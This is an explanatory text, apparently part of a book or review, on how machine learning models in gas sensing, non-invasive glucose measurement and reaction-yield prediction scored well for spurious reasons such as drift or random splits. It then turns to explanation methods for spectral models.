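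Vergara and colleagues wrote that the procedure followed "a random order", which a reader could take to include the choice of gas. Dennler and colleagues checked this against the recording times in the dataset's file names. The gases came in batches, often several weeks apart, and never alternated from one recording to the next. The positions, wind speeds and voltages also followed a sequence.

The clean-air resistances jumped between batches. They varied most on boards near the centre line of the tunnel, where Dennler and colleagues expected the most gas, so exposure to the gases may have caused much of the drift. If so, two minutes of flushing did not fully restore the sensors.

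### Identifying a gas before its release

Dennler and colleagues then tested how well they could identify the gas from the clean-air signal alone. They used about 20 recordings of each gas, all from one board at one position, wind speed and voltage, and excluded one of the board's eight sensors because it was too noisy. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates categories with flat boundaries. For each tenth-of-a-second window, they trained it on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, and they repeated this ten times.

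In the first tenth of a second, almost 20 seconds before the gas was released, the classifier identified it correctly 94.3% of the time. Random guessing among the ten gases would be right 10% of the time. From second 40 onwards, the classifier was always right.

The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's initial reading from the rest of the recording. This reduced accuracy in the first window to chance, because every recording then starts at zero. But accuracy was clearly above chance by second 5, reached about 80% at second 35, and was close to 100% by second 40.

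Drift within each recording can explain this. Suppose that a sensor's clean-air resistance during a recording is roughly

*R*(*t*) = *a* + *d t*

where *a* is the starting value and *d* is the rate of drift. Subtracting the starting value removes *a* but leaves *d t*, which is zero at first and then grows. If *d* also differs between batches, a classifier can still identify the batch, and it gets better at this as the seconds pass. The result at second 5 is the cleanest evidence. Dennler and colleagues think the gas reached the sensors between seconds 30 and 40, so some of the 80% at second 35 could come from the gas itself.

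### What the published scores are worth

At least 17 publications had used the dataset to test gas classifiers. The classifiers included deep networks and a model of the brain's olfactory circuit that Imam and Cleland published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Dennler and colleagues conclude that many or all of the publications probably overestimated their classifiers' accuracy. One warning sign was that two of the 17 also tested other datasets and got exceptionally high accuracy only on this one.

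For a less contaminated test, Dennler and colleagues selected methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara's team had recorded close together in time. They dropped the sensor that drifted most and switched to a board that drifted less. On the uncorrected signal, the classifier was right about 75% of the time before the gas release and hardly improved afterwards. After they subtracted the initial reading, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the release and then rose slowly to just over 60%.

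The 60% is not a corrected score for the whole dataset, because the chosen board stood slightly to one side of the plume and probably received less gas. The classifiers in the 17 publications may also have used real differences between the gases, but nobody can tell how much, because each gas was measured on its own dates. Blocked tests cannot always separate the effect of the gas from that of the date. If a gas appears in only one batch, holding back that batch leaves the classifier with no examples of the gas to train on.

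Dennler and colleagues worry that researchers may have abandoned good methods because they could not match these inflated scores on harder datasets. Some other uses of the recordings are unaffected. Several groups have used them to estimate the distance to a gas source from the rapid fluctuations that turbulence causes, which depend little on which gas it is. Dennler and colleagues also credit Vergara's team with making the discovery possible by publishing the raw signals and recording times. Many groups publish only a few summary numbers per recording.

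### Glucose readings from samples without glucose

Researchers have tried since the early 1990s to measure blood glucose by shining near-infrared light through the skin, so that people with diabetes would not need to draw blood. Glucose absorbs this light weakly, and water, fat, collagen and haemoglobin hide its signal. By the late 1990s, several groups had nevertheless reported success with calibration models built on spectra collected in sequence as a person's glucose changed.

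Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998), in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra*, tested whether such results require any glucose at all:

1. They simulated human near-infrared spectra with a laboratory model of tissue, and deliberately left glucose out.
2. They assigned glucose values to the successive spectra, in one version at random and in another so that the values followed a pattern over time.
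3. They built PLS models to predict the assigned values from the spectra.

The models could not predict anything when the assigned values were random, but they appeared to work when the values were ordered in time. Their errors were then essentially the same as those that other groups had published as evidence of success. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to a chance correlation between the assigned values and some uncontrolled condition that changed during the experiment. A prediction error as low as those in the earlier reports therefore does not prove that a model measures glucose.

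The result depends on how closely the laboratory sample resembles tissue. In separate work at the same laboratory, Burmeister, Chung and Arnold used 5.0 to 6.4 mm of water and 1.4 to 4.2 mm of fat to reproduce spectra taken through 6.7 mm of human webbing tissue (*Phantoms for Noninvasive Blood Glucose Sensing with Near Infrared Transmission Spectroscopy*). Living skin also moves, sweats and changes temperature, which gives a model more slow changes to exploit than a laboratory sample does.

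A small calculation shows how a linear model can do this. Suppose that an instrument adds two slow changes to its spectra as it warms up, one proportional to the time *t* in hours and the other to *t*². Someone assigns glucose values like those after a sugary drink, which start at 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), peak at 180 after one hour and return to 80 after two:

glucose = 80 + 200*t* − 100*t*²

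A model with a coefficient of 200 for the first change and −100 for the second reproduces every value exactly. Cross-validation that leaves out one spectrum at a time would not reveal the problem, because the remaining spectra give the same two coefficients. A second session without the drink would reveal it, because the model would still give a reading of 180 mg/dL after an hour even if the person's glucose stayed at 90. PLS with more components can fit more irregular curves in the same way, as long as the spectra contain enough slow changes.

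### Shuffling the values and shuffling the samples

An analyst can randomise either the reference values or the order of measurement, and these controls check different things. Kauffman, Shakya and colleagues, including Arnold, used both controls to test a chip with 112 small lasers in *Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in Tissue Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* (2025).

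They prepared 49 liquid samples from water, salt, detergent, glucose and polystyrene beads that scatter light. Each of seven glucose concentrations, from 0 to 500 mg/dL, appeared with each of seven amounts of beads, so a model could not infer glucose from the amount of scattering. They measured the samples in random order over two to three days, and predicted each sample's glucose concentration with a PLS model built on the others. Then they shuffled the glucose values among the spectra and repeated the analysis.

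| Instrument | PLS components | Error, correct values | Error, shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser chip | 10 | 7.8 mg/dL | 173 mg/dL |
| Laboratory spectrometer | 8 | 6.6 mg/dL | 170 mg/dL |

The glucose values had a standard deviation of about 167 mg/dL, so with shuffled values the models did no better than predicting the average every time. Kauffman and colleagues present this as evidence that the original models responded to glucose specifically.

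The test with shuffled reference values does not fully support that conclusion. Shuffling breaks every link between the spectra and the reference values, including a link through time. If the team had measured the samples in order of increasing glucose, a model that relied on drift would also have had a low error with the correct values and a high one with the shuffled values. The test shows only that PLS could not fit arbitrary numbers to these spectra. Drift is an unlikely explanation because the team measured the samples in random order.

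Randomizing the order of the measurements does not rule out every shortcut. Dissolved glucose displaces water, so a sample with more glucose has slightly less water in the path of the light. Only the glucose and the beads were deliberately varied in these samples, so a model could estimate glucose partly from the drop in water, much as the mango models infer dry matter. That would fail in skin, where the amount of water changes for many other reasons. Adding varying amounts of another dissolved substance would test whether a model relies on this shortcut. Kauffman and colleagues describe the experiment as a first step and expect measurements in living skin to be considerably harder.

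### What exposed each error

Researchers found both errors by checking the data and running controls, not by reading a model's coefficients. Dennler and colleagues examined the file names and then ran a classifier on clean air, which served as a blank control, meaning a measurement on a sample known to lack the substance of interest. Arnold and colleagues made a blank deliberately. A comparison of random and time-ordered values then showed that the order was responsible.

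Reading the coefficients would have helped little with the gas sensors. After the gas arrives, each resistance is the clean-air value *r*₀ plus a change Δ*r*. A linear classifier with coefficients *w* adds up

*w* · *r* = *w* · *r*₀ + *w* · Δ*r*

The same coefficients multiply both parts, so an analyst cannot tell from them which part separates the gases. An analyst who already suspects the clean-air signal can calculate *w* · *r*₀ on its own, but can also train a deep network on clean-air measurements and see whether it identifies the gas, without knowing how the network works. Blanks and randomised measurement orders are equally informative for transparent and opaque models.

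But these controls have to be part of the experiment from the start, and they take time, because alternating ten gases means clearing one out of the equipment before releasing the next. Where a random order is impractical, Dennler and colleagues recommend recording several batches of each gas at different times, so that researchers can hold some back for a blocked test. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals to show drift directly, and recording temperature, humidity and the exact time.

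Researchers cannot fully randomize the order of glucose levels in people, because a person's glucose at two o'clock depends on what it was at one o'clock. They can give volunteers plain water in one session and a sugary drink in another, or vary the timing of the drink. They can also check the model itself against the known spectrum of glucose.

### The net analyte signal

As the two-wavelength example showed, a correct model's coefficients differ from the analyte's own spectrum. According to *Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration* (Lorber, Faber and Kowalski, 1997), they should look like the net analyte signal, which is the part of the analyte's spectrum that no combination of the other substances' spectra can reproduce.

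If *s* is the analyte's spectrum per unit of concentration, and the columns of a matrix S are the spectra of the other substances, then

*s*ₙₑₜ = (I − SS⁺) *s*

S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. The product SS⁺*s* is the closest that any mixture of the other substances can come to the analyte's spectrum. Subtracting it leaves a remainder at right angles to all of their spectra. The correct regression coefficients are this remainder divided by its squared length:

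*b* = *s*ₙₑₜ / ‖*s*ₙₑₜ‖²

For the two-wavelength example, *s*ₙₑₜ is (0.64, −0.32) and its squared length is 0.512, which gives the same coefficients as before, 1.25 and −0.625.

The selectivity is the length of *s*ₙₑₜ divided by the length of *s*. It is 1 if the analyte's spectrum does not overlap with the others, and 0 if some mixture of the others can match it exactly. Lorber and colleagues calculated a related figure for protein in 50 samples of ground wheat, measured at six near-infrared wavelengths. The net protein signal made up between 0 and 2% of the total signal in each sample. When the figure is low, small changes in the rest of the signal can easily disturb the reading or be mistaken for the analyte, although the calibration is not necessarily bad.

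The formula gives two tests of a glucose model. The coefficients should again return 1 for one unit of pure glucose (*b* · *s* = 1) and 0 for an interfering substance. If a model relied only on drift, *b* · *s* could be any number. At 0.3, a real rise of 10 mg/dL would raise the reading by only 3 mg/dL. In skin, the size of *b* · *s* is harder to test than the shape of the coefficients because the light's path length is uncertain.

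The glucose spectrum has to come from a separate measurement. Lorber and colleagues also showed how to estimate the net analyte signal from the calibration spectra and reference values alone, when the interfering substances are unknown. That method helps to judge noise and spot unusual samples, but it cannot detect that a model has learned the order of the measurements instead of glucose, because it uses the reference values to identify the analyte's part of the signal. It would return a net "glucose" signal consisting of drift if applied to the glucose-free spectra and time-ordered values from 1998.

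Chemists can also build the known spectrum into the model from the start. Heise, Delbeck and Marbach (2021), in *Noninvasive Monitoring of Glucose Using Near-Infrared Reflection Spectroscopy of Skin*, warn that PLS calibrations, which they had used themselves, can include spurious correlations. They recommend combining the spectrum of glucose with measurements of how skin spectra vary when glucose hardly changes. If *g* is the glucose spectrum and Σ is the covariance matrix of that other variation, the coefficients are approximately

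*b* = Σ⁻¹*g* / (*g*ᵀΣ⁻¹*g*)

Wavelengths that vary a lot for reasons other than glucose tend to get less weight, and *b* · *g* always equals 1. The calculation uses no reference values, so an accidental match between drift and glucose cannot affect the coefficients. Drift that Σ does not include can still cause errors, but these errors appear as poor accuracy when someone compares the readings with blood tests.

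### Direct evidence of glucose in skin

Near-infrared bands are so broad that nobody can pick out glucose by eye in a skin spectrum. Raman spectroscopy produces narrower peaks. The instrument shines light of a single wavelength on the sample. Most of the scattered light keeps that wavelength, but a small part gains energy from or loses energy to the vibrations of molecules. The resulting shifts in wavelength form a set of peaks characteristic of each substance.

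Kang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Direct observation of glucose fingerprint using in vivo Raman spectroscopy*, looked for the glucose peaks directly instead of relying on a statistical model. They used pigs and a glucose clamp, in which researchers adjust an infusion to hold blood glucose at chosen levels. They aimed an 830 nm laser at the animal's ear (*A Review of Non-Invasive Optical Systems for Continuous Blood Glucose Monitoring*, 2021), with a power of 250 milliwatts and an angle of incidence of 60 degrees (*Commercial and Scientific Solutions for Blood Glucose Monitoring*, 2022). The glucose peaks were visible in the living skin, and their strength followed the reference measurements.

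Finding several peaks in the positions where a glucose solution has them is much stronger evidence of a glucose signal than a low PLS error. A drifting lamp or a warming ear could follow glucose by chance, but is very unlikely to produce those peaks. The experiment shows that the signal exists when temperature, movement and the spot on the skin are closely controlled, but not that a device can measure glucose accurately on a person going about their day.

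The next step toward ordinary use again relied on PLS. *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People* (2023) reports a separate Raman calibration for each of 160 people. Disturbances obscured the glucose peaks in the spectra, so the researchers examined the models' coefficients. These were similar from person to person, and the largest ones matched regions where a glucose solution has peaks. The researchers conclude that the correlation with glucose was not spurious.

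The match with the glucose solution is stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the similarity between people, because skin fluorescence, for example, fades under a laser and could leave a similar pattern in everyone's spectra. A readable model allows this kind of check, which would have been useful in the 1990s. With a network, the researchers could still have added an artificial glucose spectrum to the inputs and recorded the change in the output, but that change might have differed from one skin spectrum to the next.

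### Non-invasive glucose sensing in 2025 and 2026

*Sweet Light* (Spectroscopy Online, 2026) reports that no fully non-invasive glucose monitor had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by August 2026. The article describes near-infrared devices as the most mature. Their main problem is finding a calibration that works across people, skin tones, temperatures and hydration levels. Raman instruments are more specific to glucose but have been bulky. Researchers at MIT have replaced the large gratings and detectors with a simpler set of filters, which could make the instrument compact. Apple reportedly has a working prototype based on laser absorption, but it is still too large for a watch.

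Clinical evidence is improving. Kaluza and colleagues tested a mid-infrared system on patients in 2025 and reported accuracy comparable to early versions of minimally invasive meters. In 2026, Chu and colleagues tested a Raman system during oral glucose tolerance tests, in which volunteers drink a sugar solution and their glucose rises and then falls over a few hours. Spectroscopy Online calls this an important test of real-world reliability. It is more demanding than a single reading, but Arnold and colleagues reproduced this kind of smooth rise and fall within one session without glucose. Such results are more convincing if the same model also gives flat readings after volunteers drink plain water.

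The article also attributes the largest recent gains in accuracy to machine learning combined with better hardware. More flexible models can exploit a wider range of slow changes than PLS, so those gains should be tested with the same controls. Monitors with a sensor under the skin continue to advance. On 25 August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, which continuously measures glucose and ketones, for people with diabetes aged two and older.

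## Reaction yields predicted from chemical and from random descriptors

The gas and glucose models did well in tests even though their signals contained no trace of the gas or glucose. Chemists found a related problem in a model that predicts a reaction's yield, the percentage of the maximum possible product that the reaction produces. The model's inputs are calculated properties of molecules rather than a sensor signal, so chemists can't test it with a blank sample. Two critics instead gave the same kind of model random numbers as inputs, and it predicted yields almost as well.

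### The 2018 coupling experiment

The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction uses a palladium catalyst to join a carbon atom in an aromatic ring to a nitrogen atom. Drug makers value it, but it often works badly on molecules that contain an isoxazole, a five-membered ring with a bond between nitrogen and oxygen. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues at Princeton University and the drug company Merck wanted to predict when the reaction would fail. Building an isoxazole into every starting material would have taken too long, so they added isoxazoles to the mixture as separate compounds.

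A robot combined 15 aryl halides (the compounds that supply the carbon), 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and affect its behaviour), 3 bases and 23 isoxazole additives in 1,536-well plates. Testing every combination, plus controls, took 4,608 reactions. About 30% gave no product.

The team's software then calculated 120 descriptors for each reaction, such as the charge on a particular atom or the frequency of a molecular vibration. The team trained models on a random 70% of the reactions and tested them on the rest. Linear regression predicted poorly, even with penalties on large coefficients. A small neural network did much better, and a random forest did best, with a root mean square error of 7.8 percentage points of yield and an *R*² of 0.92. *R*² is the share of the variation in yield that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no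 better than always predicting the average yield, and negative for a worse one. A random forest trained on only 5% of the data, about 230 reactions, beat linear regression trained on 70%.

### How a random forest predicts a number

Breiman's forests, described earlier, classified cases by majority vote. To predict a number such as a yield, a forest averages its trees:

1. Draw reactions at random from the training set, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as the training set. The sample misses about 37% of the reactions and repeats others.
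2. Split the sample in two with a question about one descriptor, such as whether an atom's charge exceeds some value. Out of a random selection of descriptors, use the one that makes the yields within each half most alike.
3. Keep splitting until the groups are small. The average yield in a final group is the tree's prediction for any new reaction that ends up there.
4. Grow many trees this way and average their predictions.

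If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of *B* trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *B*

Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so a forest works best when its trees make different mistakes.

To find out which descriptors the forest relied on, Ahneman and colleagues scrambled one at a time, as Breiman had done with the hepatitis data, but they retrained the model each time. Four of the five most important descriptors belonged to the additive. They were the energy of the molecule's lowest empty orbital, the charges on two atoms, and the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shift of the carbon atom known as C3, which reflects the electrons around that atom. Together they suggested that additives harm the reaction when they readily accept electrons. The team hypothesized that palladium inserts itself into the additive's nitrogen–oxygen bond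 instead of reacting with the aryl halide.

They tested this in the laboratory with two isoxazoles, those with the lowest and highest predicted C3 shifts in their test set. The first did not react with a palladium compound. The second formed a new compound within an hour, and when it competed with an aryl bromide, palladium reacted with both in roughly equal amounts. This is good evidence that palladium can attack an isoxazole, but weaker evidence about the 4,608 wells, because the palladium in this test carried a different ligand from those in the screen. Ahneman and colleagues advised against reading causes directly from the ranking.

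### Random numbers in place of chemistry

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, gave each compound a random barcode and trained the same algorithm on the barcodes. "Any model that succeeds isn't using chemistry," Keiser told Chemistry World. In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), they objected that the study's design could not distinguish a model trained on chemical descriptors from one trained on random numbers.

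In the random test, every compound is familiar. Each additive appears in 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 reactions, of which about 126 fall in the training set. Its barcode differs from all the others, so the forest can use it as a name tag and learn that, say, additive 7 lowers yields by 20 points. A test reaction only puts known compounds together in a new combination, and a simple sum may predict it fairly well:

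yield ≈ average + halide effect + ligand effect + base effect + additive effect

This formula has 42 independent numbers to estimate from about 2,900 training reactions. The data are also sufficient to estimate some interactions, since each pair of halide and additive occurs in 12 reactions, about eight of them in training.

The random descriptors of an additive that was absent from training have no meaningful relation to those of the training additives, so the random forest predicts yields for the new additive from whichever known ones happen to have similar random numbers. Chemical descriptors can do better because they may place the new additive near others that behave similarly to it.

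Ahneman and colleagues had run a test of this kind in the original study. On eight unseen additives, the forest's error was 11.3 points and its *R*² was 0.83. But the halide, ligand and base were still familiar, and a model can predict a lot from those three without any information about the additive, so the result doesn't prove that the descriptors helped. In *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”*, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues reported that the chemical model significantly outperformed the random ones on unseen compounds. Estrada added in Chemistry World that the test compounds must include some with extreme effects. For an additive of average reactivity, predicting the average is already accurate.

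Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, used a different reaction to show how much test results depend on the way data are split between training and testing. They had run 1,075 reactions, combining 43 catalysts with 25 pairs of starting materials, and measured how strongly each catalyst favoured one mirror-image form of the product over the other. They trained models on 384 reactions and tested them on the other 691, once with a random split and once with some catalysts and starting materials held out of training.

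With the random split, none of three kinds of chemical descriptor did significantly better than random numbers. All three did with the held-out compounds, and one was also significantly better than the other two. When a test reaction had no components from the training data, the models using random numbers failed completely. A random split can therefore make useless descriptors look good and hide the advantage of good ones. Chuang and Keiser argue in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* that researchers should routinely design tests to expose models that succeed for the wrong reason.

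### The Princeton group's second analysis

Three years later the Princeton group adopted a stricter test, which it credited to the exchange with Chuang and Keiser. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 3,955 of the coupling reactions, leaving out one of 22 additives at a time. They compared seven kinds of model with two baselines. One was a random forest given random numbers. The other, which used no machine learning, averaged the yields of all training reactions with the same halide, ligand and base.

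Only the forest with chemical descriptors did significantly better than the baselines. It beat the forest with random numbers by 2 to 6%, which Żurański and colleagues considered too little to make the model more useful for prediction. Its error ranged from 5 to 25 points depending on the additive. On a second dataset of 740 reactions that replace an alcohol group with fluorine, all nine candidates, including the plain average, performed about equally well on unseen alcohols (*p* = 0.8).

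Chuang and Keiser were right that the random test could not show a benefit from chemistry. A benefit did exist for the coupling data, as the Princeton group claimed, but it was much smaller than an *R*² of 0.92 suggests. The plain average also matters for the wider argument about black boxes, because anyone can check it by hand and the more complicated models did not significantly improve on it for the fluorination data.

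Żurański and colleagues also noticed a weakness of random forests on this kind of data. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of reactions, but nearly every sample contains every compound. The trees therefore tend to make the same mistakes, which raises ρ in the formula above. Randomly sampling whole compounds instead of single reactions might help, but no software did this at the time.

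### What a ranking can show about a mechanism

An importance ranking lists the inputs that one model uses. A forest trained on barcodes has a ranking too, because shuffling any column it uses to tell the additives apart will raise its error. The four additive descriptors could therefore have placed near the top of the 2018 ranking simply because the choice of additive matters and those columns separate the additives well.

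In a second, more informative analysis, Żurański and colleagues replaced descriptors with random numbers and measured how much worse the forest predicted unseen additives. Replacing the descriptors of the halides, ligands or bases made no significant difference, but replacing all of the additive's descriptors made the predictions significantly worse, so those descriptors held chemical information that carried over to new compounds. Replacing the additive's descriptors one by one mostly had small and insignificant effects, because correlated descriptors can substitute for each other, as with the two interchangeable variables in Breiman's hepatitis data. The descriptors of C3 again ranked highest.

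The group then plotted the forest's average predicted yield against the C3 NMR shift and found that it rose in a step at about 150 parts per million. Most additives below the step have a hydrogen atom on C3, while those above it do not. The group therefore hypothesized, more specifically, that palladium first inserts into the nitrogen–oxygen bond, and that the additive then loses its C3 hydrogen and rearranges into another compound. Adding one such rearranged compound to the reaction severely reduced the yield. The chemists could not tell whether the rearranged compound or the earlier palladium compound causes most of the loss in yield.

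The ranking did not show any of this chemistry, or even the direction of the effect, since an importance score has no sign. Of the two additives in the 2018 laboratory test, the one with the higher C3 shift reacted with palladium, whereas in the later plot higher shifts go with higher yields. Two additives are too few to establish a trend, so the findings may be compatible, but a chemist with only the ranking could have guessed either direction.

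A ranking is useful for choosing the next experiment, and in this case it pointed to the right part of the molecule, but only the experiments gave evidence of a cause. Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) write in *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* that explaining an opaque model should reveal a mechanism if the model has learned the correct relationships. Testing a model on a random split of recombined compounds cannot establish that it has learned them.

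The Princeton group had earlier used an interpretable model for a similar purpose, fitting a linear regression to the yields of one nickel-catalysed reaction with 13 different ligands. A standard measure of ligand size did not explain the yields. A model that added a second measure of size and one electronic property did explain them, and it successfully predicted the yields with three further ligands. The chemists concluded that the best ligands are crowded at their outer edge but leave room near the metal. Each input represented a hypothesis about what affects the yield, and the sign of its coefficient gave the direction of the estimated effect. But 13 yields are few for choosing among candidate descriptors, so the predictions for the three new ligands are more convincing evidence than the fit.

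### Extrapolating with a single feature

Chemists and materials scientists usually want predictions for compounds unlike those they have already measured. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) tested whether black boxes keep their advantage there. They used nine datasets, six on materials and molecules (such as melting points, band gaps and the strength of concrete) and three on other subjects, including the weight of fish. Their interpretable model was a straight line through a single engineered feature:

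1. Sort the samples into clusters with similar inputs, and assign whole clusters to training, validation or testing.
2. Raise the inputs to various powers or take their logarithms, and multiply two to five of the results together at random. Do this 500,000 times.
3. Keep the product that correlates best with the target in the validation set.
4. Fit a slope and an intercept to the training set.

For the heat capacity of organic molecules, one such feature was the square root of the vibrational energy divided by the cube root of a rotational constant. A chemist can make sense of this feature because molecules store heat by vibrating and rotating.

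Muckley and colleagues compared these lines with a random forest and a neural network that used all the original inputs. They repeated the comparison with random splits. The errors below are divided by the standard deviation of the test values, so a model that always predicted the test average would have an error of 1.

| | Random splits | Unseen clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, straight line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
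| Median error, black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Splits won by black boxes | 87% | 60% |
| Splits won by the straight line | 13% | about 40% |

The linear model's error was twice that of the black-box models within the range of the training data, but only about 5% larger on unseen clusters. Muckley and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the trade-off between interpretability and performance, especially for extrapolation.

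The near-tie arose mainly because the black boxes got much worse, not because the lines extrapolated well. Errors of 0.81 and 0.77 correspond to *R*² values of about 0.34 and 0.41, too low for most practical uses. These errors are averages, and results differed widely between datasets. The line almost always did better on fish weight and heat capacity, where the engineered feature correlated strongly with the target. A line can predict values outside the training range, but a forest can never predict a fish heavier than the heaviest one it was trained on, because it averages training values.

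The comparison may also have favoured the linear models slightly. Muckley and colleagues chose each feature by its fit to a validation cluster outside the training data, but ran the black boxes with default settings and without using that cluster. In most cases, adding the engineered feature to the black boxes' inputs improved their extrapolation or left it unchanged. Someone who cares only about accuracy could therefore add the feature to a black box. For users who want to understand the result, a 5% larger error is a small drawback, provided they would trust either model so far from its training data.

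### Yield prediction in 2025 and 2026

Scores on random splits of the 2018 coupling data have kept rising. Mirji, Madiyar and colleagues reached an *R*² of 0.969 in *Role-Aware Morgan Fingerprints for Reaction Yield Prediction* (2026), using a small neural network whose inputs count the fragments in each molecule. They caution that all current methods learn correlations, not the causes of a failed reaction. Xie, Wang and colleagues reached 0.980 in *RxnPFN* (2026), using a pretrained network for tables, similar in kind to TabPFN. Its error was 3.8 points, about half that of the 2018 forest.

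These scores are now a poor guide to how well a model will predict yields for new chemistry. *RxnCLF* (2026) describes the public coupling datasets as covering a narrow region of reaction space, with a few starting materials varied within one or a few types of reaction. *Uni-Mol3* (2025) used four harder test sets from the same data, each with additives absent from training, and its network beat the competing models on 11 of 12 measures. That is a better test, although the halides, ligands and bases still appear in the training data.

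Xie and colleagues measured how much accuracy their own model loses when the catalyst is new. The target is again how strongly a catalyst favours one mirror-image product over the other.

| Reactions | Number | *R*², random split | *R*², unseen catalysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldol reactions | 13,360 | 0.737 | 0.164 |
| Michael additions, organic catalysts | 9,194 | 0.802 | 0.299 |
| Michael additions, metal catalysts | 1,651 | 0.780 | 0.021 |

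In the last row, the model was hardly better than predicting the average. Eight years after the dispute over random descriptors, a state-of-the-art model can still lose most of its accuracy when the test reactions include components that were not in its training data.

Models built on a chemist's knowledge of the mechanism remain competitive in such cases. For nine held-out reactions from a study by Gallarati and colleagues, a model based on calculated properties of the reaction's intermediate stages was more accurate than the network of Xie and colleagues. The network became the more accurate of the two only after Xie and colleagues had it predict how each reaction would differ from a measured one that shared a ligand or starting material. Its predictions then closely matched those of a simple additive formula. For ten new acids used with cobalt catalysts, the original study's model had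 an *R*² of 0.775 and the network 0.267. Knowledge of the chemistry helped there, but the original study's model is a support vector machine, so not all of its calculation is readable.

A few new measurements can help more than a better model. When Xie and colleagues predicted the selectivity of palladium reactions reported in a publication that was missing from the table, the average error was 18.1 points. Adding four measured reactions from that publication cut the error to 5.9 points. In *Applying active learning toward building a generalizable model for Ni photoredox* (Souza, 2025), an algorithm picks the reactions whose outcomes the current model predicts with the least certainty. Chemists run these reactions, and the results extend the model to new starting materials with as few experiments as possible.

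## Explaining opaque models of Raman and infrared spectra

The importance rankings in the reaction-yield studies described which inputs a model relied on across a whole dataset. A doctor whose instrument classifies a patient's tissue as cancerous would want to know what in that patient's spectrum led to the result. A post hoc method can offer an explanation without changing the model, so a hospital could in principle keep an accurate black box and still get reasons for its output. Those reasons are hard to check because nobody usually knows the correct explanation.

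The field is young. Contreras and Bocklitz (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*, searched the literature up to June 2023 and found 21 journal articles that met their criteria, the earliest from 2020. Nine used SHAP, four used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, and three used LIME or similar masking methods.

### Cancer diagnosis from tissue spectra

In *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of models for two kinds of cancer. One dataset held Raman spectra of patients' oesophageal tissue, and the other held infrared spectra of oral tissue. Spectroscopists give peak positions in both kinds of spectra in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), the number of waves per centimetre.

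The oesophageal models had to distinguish normal tissue from cancer and high-grade dysplasia, a severe abnormality that can become cancer. The team trained them on spectra from two spectrometers and tested them on spectra from a third. A small CNN was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a ResNet, a larger kind of network, which had first been trained on spectra of bacteria.

There were too few oral spectra to train a deep network, so the team separated malignant from benign tissue with PLS-DA, the version of PLS that predicts categories. With three components, it was 93.48% accurate. Getting 43 out of 46 correct would give the same figure, so it may rest on a small number of samples. The result also doesn't show that linear models are better at diagnosing cancer, because the tissues, instruments and tests all differed.

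### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work

SHAP starts from the difference between a model's output for one spectrum and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. It uses a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* keep their measured values and the others take substitute values, such as their averages over the dataset. The factor in the first brackets makes φ*ᵢ* the average change in output when input *i* gets its measured value back, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be restored.

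Suppose a model uses three bands of a spectrum. A and B lie on the same peak and carry the same information, while C lies elsewhere. With all three set to their average values, the model gives a 0.1 probability of disease. Restoring the measured values of A, B or both raises it to 0.5. Restoring C alone raises it to 0.3, and restoring C along with A or B raises it to 0.9.

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
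|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A spectrum with 584 wavenumbers has more than 10¹⁷⁵ possible sets, so software has to approximate the values, for example by sampling some of the sets.

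LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the spectrum, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The explanation *g* is the simple model that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

*L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the black box *f* on the copies, π weights the copies by closeness, and Ω penalizes complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, a second run can give different coefficients.

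Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a row of outputs along the spectrum. Grad-CAM calculates how much a slight increase in each output would change the score for a class, and averages this over the row to get one weight per filter. It then multiplies each row by its weight, adds the rows together, and sets negative sums to zero. The result shows where the filters that raise the class score responded. It has only as many points as the last layer has positions, often far fewer than the spectrum, so the highlighted regions are broad and can be slightly off the peak.

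### Why neighbouring wavenumbers cause trouble

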